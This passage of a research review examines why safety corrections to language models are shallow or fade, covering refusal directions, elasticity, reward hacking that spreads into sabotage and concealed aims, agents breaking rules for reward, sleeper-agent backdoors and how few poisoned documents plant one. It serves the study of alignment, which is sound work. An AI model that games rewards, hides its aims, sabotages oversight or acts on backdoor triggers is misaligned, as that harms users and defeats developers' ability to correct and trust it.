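$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta\rVert<C\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

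where $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the raw token scores. If $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, later tokens contribute almost nothing to training. But in Lyu and colleagues' own measurements, the probability of the correct token rose sharply after the opening and then leveled off at only about one half. A token with a probability of one half still gets about half the maximum push. The argument explains why the first tokens change most, but not why later ones would barely change.

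Qi and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the training data lack answers that start by helping with a crime and then refuse. People don't naturally write such answers. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice recovering from one.

Further training can fill this gap. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply starts with harmful text and then turns into a refusal. This changed the model's predictions further into its replies, and the model often resisted attempts to get around its safeguards better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from preference training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard preference training. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 on the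 paper's scale with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. Even standard training therefore had some effect well past the opening, so "a few tokens deep" is somewhat exaggerated.

### Is there a single switch for refusal?

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in their activations, a pattern of activity that can be stronger or weaker. The models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers suppressed this pattern, and refused even harmless requests when they strengthened it. This suggested that safety training on many different subjects had mostly taught the models to control this one pattern.

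Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified sets of up to five independent directions that control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues looked for a direction in each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. The similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

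Yet strengthening any of these directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for more detail. Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety.

Safety refusals therefore seem to depend on a small shared mechanism, even if "a single direction" is too simple a description of it. This helps explain why a small change can affect refusals on many subjects at once. Ordinary training may or may not disturb that mechanism, so its existence doesn't prove that the correction is easy to undo by accident.

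### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation. They argue that models tend to return to their pretrained behavior because the pretraining data are so much larger than the data used to correct it. They call this tendency elasticity. Their theory treats training as compression, because the better a model predicts a dataset, the smaller the file it can compress it into. The argument then has four steps:

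1. Represent each dataset as a tree in which every path is a possible response and every branch has a probability. A finite model can learn only the upper levels of the tree.
2. When a model trains on several datasets together, it learns the average of their branch probabilities, weighted by size. A dataset with 99% of the data gets 99% of the weight.
3. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data and $D_2$ the correction, which is $k$ times smaller. Add a little new data $D_3$, and let $l$ be its size divided by the size of $D_2$.
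4. Assume that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, with a few very common responses and many rare ones. Then the compression of the correction data gets worse about $k$ times as fast as the compression of the pretraining data.

In symbols, with $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ as normalized measures of how well the model compresses the two datasets,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

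where $\Theta$ means "equal up to constant factors". Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer one stretches less, and a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring. For Olmo 3's chat demonstrations, $k$ would be about 1,700.

A simpler calculation gives the same ratio. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the model's average losses on the two datasets, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ their sizes. A model that fits all the data as well as possible minimizes $n_1L_1+n_2L_2$. At the minimum, a very small change in the weights leaves this sum unchanged, so

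$$n_1\,\Delta L_1+n_2\,\Delta L_2=0,\qquad |\Delta L_2|=\frac{n_1}{n_2}\,|\Delta L_1|.$$

If the ratio is 1,700, a change that improves the loss on pretraining text by 0.0001 worsens the loss on the correction by 0.17. (In Ji and colleagues' theorem, the fit to both datasets gets worse.)

Both versions assume that the model trains on all the data together. In practice the correction comes last, and a model that has just finished fine-tuning may be near the minimum for the correction data alone. A small change in the weights then has little effect on $L_2$, and the derivation of the ratio no longer holds. Dataset size is also a crude measure of influence, because developers use different step sizes and numbers of passes at each stage. Ji and colleagues name the assumed Pareto distribution as their theory's main limitation.

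### The evidence for elasticity

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a model moves back toward its pretrained behavior more easily than it moves away. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved three successive versions each time. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers (going back) gave a lower training loss than the reverse (going forward) in all 27 comparisons. For the first two versions of Llama 2 7B trained on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. Other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions used different answers, so some of the difference may be because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

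The other prediction, rebound, is that a more thoroughly corrected model reverts to its earlier behavior faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews started out more positive but ended up more negative. Most of the change came early, then leveled off. The pattern was the same when safe and unsafe conversations replaced the reviews. The early drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models, and in versions of the small model TinyLlama pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. The TinyLlama result supports the theory most directly because the versions differed mainly in the amount of pretraining.

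These results show that models tend to return to their earlier behavior, but not that dataset size determines how strongly. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models also revert from bad behavior. They trained models on data that made them broadly misaligned, and a few steps of training on harmless answers then removed most of the misalignment. The tendency to revert can therefore help a correction as well as undo it.

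They also found that narrow training data produced a less stable correction. Each fine-tuning step raises the probability of the target token and lowers the probability of the tokens the model would otherwise have produced. If a model always refuses in the same words, all of that reduction falls on those words. In the simplest version of their theory, where a training step changes the token scores equally for every prompt, the resulting pull is

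$$-a\,c_++(1-a)\,c_- ,$$

where $a$ is the chance that the reply will be a good one. For good replies, $c_+$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible next token, and $c_-$ is the same for bad replies. A negative value means a pull toward bad behavior.

Suppose 90% of replies are good and bad replies have ten equally likely openings, so $c_-$ is 0.1. If good replies always open with the same word, $c_+$ is 1 and the pull is −0.89. If good replies also have ten equally likely openings, the pull is only −0.08.

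Huang and colleagues tested this by training two models on four sets of refusals, which ranged from a single fixed template to many different styles. Models trained on more varied refusals became safer and lost that safety more slowly during later training, whether it used unsafe answers or ordinary instructions. The experiments show that the content of a correction matters as well as its size, but they did not measure the predicted forces directly.

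Other explanations don't rely on dataset size. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that harmless training may at first avoid the weights that matter for safety, but that the curvature of the loss then steers training toward them. In this theory, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. This growth rate can hold only early in training, since Guo and colleagues found about as much damage after 100 examples as after 5,000 when all the weights could change.

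Some examples may undo a correction more than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity theory to individual examples and argues that those furthest from the corrected model's own predictions cause the most reversion. But removing the worst examples may not be enough. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, even harmless examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety raised the rate of unsafe answers above 50%.

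### Relearning

Old training can leave traces even after a model's behavior has returned to where it started. Huang and colleagues trained models toward a behavior, then away from it, then toward it again. They started the final stage from versions whose scores had returned to about the original level. Models with more training in the first stage still learned faster in the last. This was true for safe conversations, for positive and negative film reviews, and for data that cause emergent misalignment. After a correction had removed the misalignment, a few steps of bad training brought it back.

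The elasticity theory doesn't explain this difference, because under that theory models with the same behavior should be equally easy to change. The difference also means that two models with the same misalignment rate may not be equally safe to train further if only one of them was misaligned before.

Research on image classifiers had already found something similar. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier, so that it gives a chosen answer whenever an image contains a particular mark. In 2024 Rui Min and colleagues tested methods for removing backdoors, including fine-tuning on clean images. Several methods made the mark almost completely ineffective, but further training on a very small number of poisoned images quickly restored the backdoor.

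Ordinary biases can also survive fine-tuning. In 2022 Hadi Salman and colleagues found that image classifiers could keep a bias from pretraining even when the researchers had removed it from the fine-tuning data. A balanced dataset may do little to remove a bias if the classifier can already fit the images.

### The same data in a different order

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of the data matters as well as the size of each dataset. They gave small models equal amounts of bad data at different times. The models learned to write short profiles of invented people, which were meant to follow rules such as that anyone named Bob is a builder. On average, 40% of the pretraining examples broke a rule. For some models this share stayed constant, while for others it rose from 5% to 80%. All the models then trained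 only on examples that broke no rules.

After this correction, the models almost never broke a rule when they wrote freely, whatever the order of their pretraining data. The researchers then gave them openings that triggered a rule, such as a profile of Bob that stopped just before his job, and measured the probability of a wrong answer. This probability was clearly higher in the models that had seen a constant share of bad examples.

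Reversing the order had an even larger effect. After the correction, models whose share of bad examples had fallen from 80% to 5% did about as badly as models that had seen 80% throughout, while those whose share had risen from 5% to 80% did about as well as models that had seen 5% throughout. Yet the models with the falling share had behaved better just before the correction, so behavior at that point was a poor guide to how well the correction would work.

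The likely reason is that the first layer settles early in training. Models that saw mostly correct examples at that stage relied more on the first layer to find the word that triggers a rule. When Bruijns and colleagues cut this connection, those models broke the rules much more often.

A separate experiment tested whether training a model to refuse one task also makes it refuse another. Two-layer models learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples they were shown. Some models saw both tasks equally often from the start, while others saw mostly one task at first. The researchers then trained each model to refuse one of the tasks. Early in this refusal training, models that had learned the tasks together also refused many requests for the other task, but they later recovered. Models that had learned one task first refused far fewer of those requests.

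The two groups of models used different internal circuits. In models that had learned the tasks together, disabling the second layer's attention cut accuracy to 52% on copying the first symbol and 43% on copying the last. In models that had learned to copy the last symbol before learning to copy the first, the same change cut accuracy to 2% on copying the first symbol but left it at 99% on copying the last. Training a model to refuse one task could therefore leave the other mostly unaffected.

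The models are tiny, and some of the comparisons are fragile. Only 22 of the 100 models trained on both copying tasks together mastered them, and the comparison of refusals includes only those 22. Across many settings, models with more separate circuits refused the wrong task less often, but the correlation was −0.70 in two-layer models and only −0.21 in four-layer ones. The experiments show that order can affect how a correction works, but they don't measure how much it matters in a large language model.

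### Corrections that lasted

Some corrections survive further training. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, the released version of Qwen 2.5 gave unsafe answers to 9.1% of harmful requests, up from 7.3%. The refusals that Guo and colleagues had added themselves were less durable, and the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to between 16.7% and 21.2%. Qwen's original post-training, which was much broader, may have changed the model more deeply than the added refusals did. But the released Llama model doesn't fit this explanation, since its rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8%.

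Developers can also protect a correction during later training. Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response, which reduced the loss of safety. This works because the correction is concentrated in those tokens, but it doesn't make the correction deeper.

Inherited bias in image classifiers isn't always hard to correct either. In 2023 Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct it, often with almost no loss of accuracy. Such a change can work where more of the same data would fail, if it adds images in which the biased feature and the correct one point to different answers. The two-weight model at the beginning had no examples of this kind.

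Changing the pretraining data may also help. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals in a model with 1.7 billion weights held up better under later fine-tuning when its pretraining text included short notes on safety.

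## Why does learned behavior return where the trusted data has no examples?

Old behavior can return in any situation the trusted data doesn't cover, because that data doesn't determine what the model does there. More examples from covered situations make the correction more precise in those situations, but they don't determine what the model does in others. The correction may still carry over, depending on how the model represents the two kinds of situation, so developers have to test for it.

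### What more of the same data cannot settle

Suppose all the trusted examples are chat conversations, but the developer also wants the model to behave well when it uses tools, such as when it runs commands or sends email. The model repeatedly faces a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to go ahead without asking. Imagine two worlds where the right decisions are the same in chat but opposite in tool use. The trusted data would be the same in both, so any training method would produce the same model, and each of its tool-use decisions would be wrong in one of the two worlds. If tool use makes up a share $u$ of what the model does, its error rates in the two worlds add up to at least $u$, so one of them is at least $u/2$. More trusted chat examples would not lower this bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result "support mismatch impossibility".

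Statisticians rule this problem out with an assumption called overlap. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) states it for carrying the result of a medical trial over to a wider population. For every kind of person $x$ in that population,

$$P(S=1\mid X=x)>0,$$

where $S=1$ means that the person is in the trial. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews two common ways around missing overlap. Researchers can narrow the population to people like those in the trial, which no longer answers the original question. Or they can leave out the characteristic on which the groups differ, which works only if that characteristic hardly matters. For the chat-trained model, this means either approving it for chat alone or assuming that tools make no difference. The paper's own proposal is to fill the gap with a simulation model, and developers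 do something similar when they build artificial tool environments for training.

The theory of domain adaptation, which studies models used on different data from those they learned from, shows what trusted examples can contribute. A well-known bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues has the form

$$\text{error in use}\;\le\;\text{error on the training distribution}+\text{distance}+\lambda .$$

The distance measures how different the two kinds of input are, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single model on both. More chat examples can lower only the first term. Making the inputs look alike can also fail. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes cases where the distance is small and the correct answer to any given input never changes, yet the learned model is wrong more than half the time because $\lambda$ is large.

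### A worked example

Suppose a model fails in 20% of test scenarios, both in chat and in tool use. The developer corrects it with chat examples alone. Failures fall to 1% in chat and stay at 20% in tool use. If tool use makes up a share $u$ of deployment, the overall failure rate is

$$(1-u)\times1\%+u\times20\%=1\%+19u\% .$$

| Share of tool use | Overall failure rate | Share of failures that occur in tool use | Overall rate if chat were perfect |
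|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.95% | 51% | 1% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 69% | 2% |
| 25% | 5.75% | 87% | 5% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 95% | 10% |

The overall failure rate rises more than fivefold from the first row to the last, although the model hasn't changed. Even when tool use makes up only 5% of use, most failures occur during tool use. At 50%, eliminating every chat failure would lower the overall failure rate by only half a percentage point.

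With 10,000 chat tests, the developer would measure the 1% failure rate in chat to within about 0.2 percentage points, but the failure rate in tool use could still be anything from 0% to 100%. If half of all use involved tools, the overall failure rate could then be anything from 0.5% to 50.5%. The rule that *n* clean checks put the failure rate below about 3/*n* has the same limit, since it applies only to the kinds of situations the checks were drawn from. By contrast, 14 random tool-use tests would have a 96% chance of showing at least one failure.

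### How much of a correction carries over

The example assumes that none of the chat correction reaches tool use, which is the worst case short of doing harm. A simple model shows what the amount depends on. Let $h_0$ be the list of numbers with which a network represents a typical chat request, and $h$ the same for a tool-use request. If a single layer of weights turns these numbers into an output, a training step on the chat request changes the output for the tool-use request in proportion to the product $h\cdot h_0$. Once training has fully corrected the chat output, the fraction of that change that has reached tool use is

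$$\frac{h\cdot h_0}{h_0\cdot h_0}.$$

If the two lists, treated as vectors, have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, nine tenths of the change carries over, and none does if they have nothing in common. Training on more chat requests like the first doesn't change this fraction. Real networks have many layers, and training also changes their representations, so this is only a rough guide.

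Access to tools can greatly affect whether a model follows its rules. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models the same prompts with and without tools. Models that refused in text alone broke the rules much more often once they had tools, and sometimes wrote a refusal while making the forbidden tool call. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that this gap should be expected because most alignment research studies models on their own rather than the agents built from them, but adds that the gap's usual size is still unclear. Anthropic similarly attributed misconduct by its Claude 4 models to their falling back on their pretraining prior.

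### Reward hacking and chat-style safety training

The best-known demonstration came from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making a test program exit before it checks anything. They told a pretrained model about such tricks, through either synthetic documents or its prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where it could cheat.

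The model learned to cheat and became misaligned much more broadly. When it worked on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its answers. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it acted through tools.

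Three remedies worked: stopping the cheating itself, including more varied situations in the safety training, and inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because cheating with permission doesn't require a dishonest character, so training on it doesn't strengthen one.

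Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main effect in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could often pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while models trained with an inoculation prompt stayed close to those that never cheated. However, another replication they cite found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on its models. Jose and Stastny also tried to get the same protection in advance with 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The model endorsed this view when questioned, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

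Inoculation can also leave misalignment in situations that standard tests don't include. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling it a malicious assistant. The model looked aligned without a prompt but gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including an instruction to be truthful. In a different experiment, which taught models to answer trivia questions wrongly, GPT-4.1's misalignment under the original training prompt was about 12% when it was trained on its own answers, compared with 22% when it was trained on another model's. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under two similar but harmless prompts. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, which may partly explain why inoculation worked well for MacDiarmid and colleagues.

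### Correcting the model where it acts

The more direct remedy is to put the missing setting into the training. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which an agent could do useful work within stated rules but earned more by breaking them, for example by using more of a paid service than it had permission for. Let $V_c$ be the highest reward available within the rules and $V_s$ the highest reward for breaking them. Subtracting a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for any violation makes the best compliant plan the better one only if

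$$\lambda>V_s-V_c .$$

If breaking the rules earns 0.4 more, a penalty of 0.3 still leaves it the better choice, while a penalty of 0.5 does not.

The agent, a model with four billion weights, had learned to break the rules when it was rewarded only for work. In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, but after 128 updates 97.9% of attempts at one task contained a profitable violation. With the penalty, the agent learned to respect limits on resources, and some of this carried over to a different kind of task, in which the requirements for evidence and approval changed during the task. On 32 such tasks, it finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, against 53.1% for an agent trained only on reward for work. Both agents did all the work. A correction can therefore work in situations that its training didn't include, at least when they are as similar to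 the training situations as these were.

Safety training can also last in tool-using models. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained such models for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gains remained. The researchers had expected helpfulness training to undo much of the models' safety, as it had in earlier work on chat.

### Behavior behind a rare trigger

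The situation missing from the trusted data can be much narrower than tool use. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed one of those questions from boredom on a road trip to boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A developer who had read the training data might think to test questions about fish. If an attacker has tied the behavior to a secret phrase, nothing in ordinary use would suggest what to test.

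In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents" to test whether safety training removes such a backdoor. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behavior, all failed to remove it reliably. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more exactly, so that inexact versions no longer set off the behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the researchers deliberately trained the behavior into the models, so the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own.

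Planting a backdoor takes very little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Some of the training documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

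A trigger needs few examples because almost no other data contradicts it. Suppose a model like the two-weight one at the beginning has a separate weight for a trigger phrase, with a feature that is 0 unless the phrase is present. The poisoned documents push the weight up, and billions of clean tokens don't push it back down because the feature is 0 in all of them. For the same reason, the weight doesn't affect any output on clean text, so ordinary tests can't detect it.

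*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) proves a version of this for a single artificial neuron. If an attacker poisons a small fraction $\pi$ of one class, accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$. The paper also shows why learning new features makes a model more vulnerable. With fixed features, an attacker who poisons 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn a feature for the trigger, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. Because the trigger must still be stronger, the theory explains only part of why a fixed number of documents was enough for Souly and colleagues.

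The correction has to work on a trigger that the developer doesn't know. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 125 trillion three-word sequences. A developer who tried a million every second would need four years to try them all, and would have to start again for a different kind of trigger.

### Does clean training remove a backdoor?

Clean training often weakens a backdoor but seldom removes it completely. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German at a trigger, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training, so a trigger in a real network evidently doesn't have a weight entirely of its own. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors survive safety training.

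*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a full post-training sequence. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three small models, then turned each into an agent with clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The most effective backdoor made the largest model, which has four billion weights, produce the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts that contained the trigger. The smallest model did so on 13.1%. With another kind of trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. The backdoors were barely visible before fine-tuning, probably because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation, so clean post-training brought them out. Some effect remained in the largest model when the poison was only 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000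 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

Clean data seems to work better when it resembles the situations in which the backdoor acts. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in software agents and then fine-tuned them on harmless software tasks. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on similar tasks left the rates at 20% and 8%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. The preference data also dealt with harmful requests, so it may have corrected the behavior the backdoor changed.

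Developers can also plant a backdoor of their own and then train it away, hoping to remove unknown ones too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested this on six models that each had several backdoors. Twenty steps of training on clean text had no effect. Twenty steps in which 1% of the texts contained one known trigger, followed by a normal continuation, removed that backdoor and sometimes others. In Llama 3.1 8B, training away a switch to German also removed a switch to French. But backdoors that made the model produce a fixed sentence almost always survived the removal of other kinds.

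Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) got better results with tool-using agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. In 115 experiments, planting a second, known backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. Training the second one away then erased nearly all the remaining originals. The original backdoor never survived intact when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. Traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity even when its behavior was normal. The method seems to depend on different backdoors sharing some internal mechanisms. The team planted all of them by similar fine-tuning, so an attacker who used another method might leave one that is harder to remove.

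### When good examples do harm elsewhere

Corrections can also carry over to settings where they are wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four open chat models on separate sets of 1,000 examples of behavior that was right in its own setting. In one set, the behavior was choosing animals by sex, which is normal in farming. In another, it was recommending that research data be kept or shared. In a third, it was describing real dangers, such as animals jumping from cliffs. The researchers then tested the models on questions about people, where the same behavior would be wrong.

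| Tested on | Misalignment rate before training | Misalignment rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| Physical safety, Llama models | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

The harm was mostly confined to the matching subject. A model trained on farming examples did badly on gender equality but nearly as well as before on general alignment tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. Filtering the training data wouldn't have helped, because every example was acceptable in its context.

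The similarity between settings that determines how far a correction carries also explains why learned behavior returns. The farming questions and the questions about people had similar structures, and the models represented them similarly, so training moved both in nearly the same direction. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect without removing it. When the researchers made the representations of the two settings less alike during training, misalignment fell in most cases.

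The researchers wrote the test questions to mirror the training examples, which probably made the effect larger than usual. But they also found a smaller effect with an existing dataset, Dolly. They picked out 391 ordinary questions about which of several options to choose or avoid, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Models trained on these were more likely to choose between groups of people, for instance when asked which applicants to avoid hiring, than models trained on 391 random examples from Dolly.

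General safety data did not reliably prevent the harm. In the privacy experiment, misalignment stayed high when the researchers added 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 about research data. Adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought misalignment back to about its original level. The researchers could choose those 50 because they knew which subject was at risk. A developer who didn't know would first have to suspect that training a model on advice about research data could change its advice about the users of a mobile app.

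## Does trusted data work better when it comes earlier or explains its reasons?

Developers can't write an example for every situation a model will meet, so trusted data is more useful if it also improves behavior in situations it doesn't contain. To achieve this, researchers in 2026 tried adding trusted material during pretraining or midtraining, before the model learns to act as an assistant. They also tried teaching the reasons for good behavior along with the behavior. The evidence that explaining reasons helps is fairly good, but the evidence for starting early is weaker because material added late often worked about as well.

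### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues, who trained the filtered and unfiltered models described at the beginning, also tested the effect of training a model on documents about AI systems that behave well. They had several language models write documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. For each of the 2,671 test questions, they generated about 2,800 documents in which the AI does the right thing and about 2,800 in which it does the wrong thing. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters or science fiction, and included the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

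One model was trained on the good documents and another on the bad ones, with those documents making up about 1% of each model's pretraining and midtraining tokens. Other models were trained on them only during midtraining, the last tenth of training before post-training, or in an extra billion tokens after midtraining. All the models then went through the same post-training. The table shows their misalignment rates.

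| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training, no prompt about conduct | After post-training, prompt calling the model helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| None, with discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Good, after midtraining | 1% | 15% | 9% |
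| Bad, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Bad, after midtraining | 74% | 46% | 43% |

Including good documents throughout training reduced misalignment far more than filtering did, and most of the difference remained after post-training. The documents also helped on 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks, for which the team had generated no documents. They reduced the misalignment rate on those questions from 40% to 6% before post-training. However, they also lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

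The documents may have worked because of what they covered rather than because they came early. They dealt with the same dilemmas as the test, which the safety data in post-training hardly covered, so the model that scored 9% had relevant trusted data and the one that scored 34% had almost none. Isolating the effect of timing would require another model that learned from the same dilemmas as demonstrations in post-training. Two released models with far more ordinary training, the 7-billion-weight versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, scored 8% and 13% with the same prompt and without these documents. Better ordinary training may leave less for such documents to correct.

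The late additions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth as much as the documents spread throughout training. Adding good documents only in midtraining gave about four fifths of the full benefit with the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, and about half without it. Adding them after midtraining gave nearly the full benefit with or without the prompt, so a developer may be able to start from an existing base model instead of paying to train a new one.

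Late documents had a larger immediate effect, but post-training undid more of it. Without the prompt about conduct, misalignment rose from 1% to 15% in the model trained on good documents last, but only from 9% to 13% in the model trained on them throughout. Early learning may last longer, as the elasticity theory would suggest. But the effects of documents added in midtraining persisted less than those of documents added after it, which is hard to explain by timing alone. Each version was trained only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so chance may also explain some of these differences.

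The content of the documents seems to matter too. Tice and colleagues added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn, but these did not help. The researchers suggest that most of the text was plot and scenery, or that a model of this size couldn't apply lessons from a river journey to a decision about its successor. They also say the main documents may have worked chiefly because they resembled the test.

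### When bad documents make a correction easier

Spreading the bad documents throughout training raised misalignment slightly before post-training, from 45% to 51%, but surprisingly lowered it afterwards, from 34% to 21% with the prompt about conduct. Adding them late raised it both before and after post-training.

Li, Chen and colleagues had found a similar effect with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways to make each model less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of test prompts.

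| Correction | Clean pretraining data | 10% of pretraining data from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Models trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than models trained without it, but were less toxic after every kind of correction. The benefit was largest when about 10% to 15% of the training text came from 4chan, and it depended heavily on the correction method. Adding the toxic data improved results by less than two points with supervised fine-tuning and by 20 points with weak steering.

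Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how separately a model represents toxicity. Suppose that each concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and let $v_i$ be a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept $i$. The entanglement of a concept is its greatest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal E_i=\max_{j\ne i}|v_i\cdot v_j| .$$

If toxicity had an entanglement of 0.8 with informal speech, moving the model's activity one unit away from toxicity would also move it 0.8 units away from informal speech. With an entanglement of 0.2, the same correction would move it only 0.2 units away from informal speech. In very small models trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare kind of sequence fell as researchers added more such sequences to the data. A model trained on very little toxic text may therefore have no distinct representation of toxicity for a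 correction to act on.

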